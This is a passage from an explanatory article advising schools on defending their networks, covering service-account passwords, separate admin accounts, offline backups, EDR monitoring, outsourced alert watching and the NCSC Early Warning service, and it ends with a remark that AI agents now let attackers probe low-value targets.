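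2. Replace the passwords of service accounts. Long random passwords make Kerberoasting impractical. Windows can manage many of these accounts itself, choosing such a password and changing it every 30 days by default. The technician should also remove administrator rights that a service doesn't need, in case the attackers get the account some other way.

3. Give administrators separate accounts for separate jobs. A technician should read email with an ordinary account, repair office computers with a second one and use a domain administrator account only on domain controllers and one or two dedicated machines. If attackers then dump the memory of a library computer, they won't find a domain administrator's credentials there. This is free, but it is inconvenient, and technicians in a hurry will be tempted to ignore it. CISA also recommends multifactor authentication that resists phishing, which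 makes a stolen password less useful for logging in from outside.

4. Keep backups that a domain administrator can't delete, and practice restoring them. Backups would not have prevented the theft of a database in this incident. They come before monitoring because they limit the damage from ransomware even if every other measure has failed. The attacker at the UK schools tried to reach the backup software, so at least one copy should be offline or use accounts outside the domain. A restore test once a term also shows how long the school would be without its records.

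5. Put monitoring on every machine, servers first. Attackers look for the computers without it, and a single unprotected server can hold the credentials that open the rest. The school should turn on blocking and automatic isolation for ordinary computers from the start. If it can afford EDR for only some machines, the domain controllers and database servers matter most, though someone should approve any disconnection of those.

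6. Pay someone outside to watch the alerts, or share the cost with other schools. Two technicians can't cover nights, weekends and the summer holiday, and alerts that nobody reads are worth little. The contract should allow the provider to isolate machines and disable accounts. A provider that can only telephone the school at 3 a.m. won't save much time.

Kaspersky sells a service of the sixth kind, as do many competitors. Schools that can't afford one may get some help from their governments. Britain's NCSC runs a free Early Warning service that tells organizations about signs of compromise in their networks. It notified 8,500 organizations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026 (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*), and enrollment rose by 52 percent (techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*). The service can pass on only what the NCSC learns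 from its sources, so it doesn't replace monitoring inside the network. A college in Latin America or Africa would have to ask its national computer emergency team whether it offers anything similar.

A school can begin by listing everything it exposes to the internet, including forgotten systems such as an old alumni site or a timetable server. Roth argues that obscurity used to protect such systems because skilled attackers were scarce and focused on valuable targets. AI agents can examine less valuable targets too, so he advises organizations to take offline any service they can't justify keeping.
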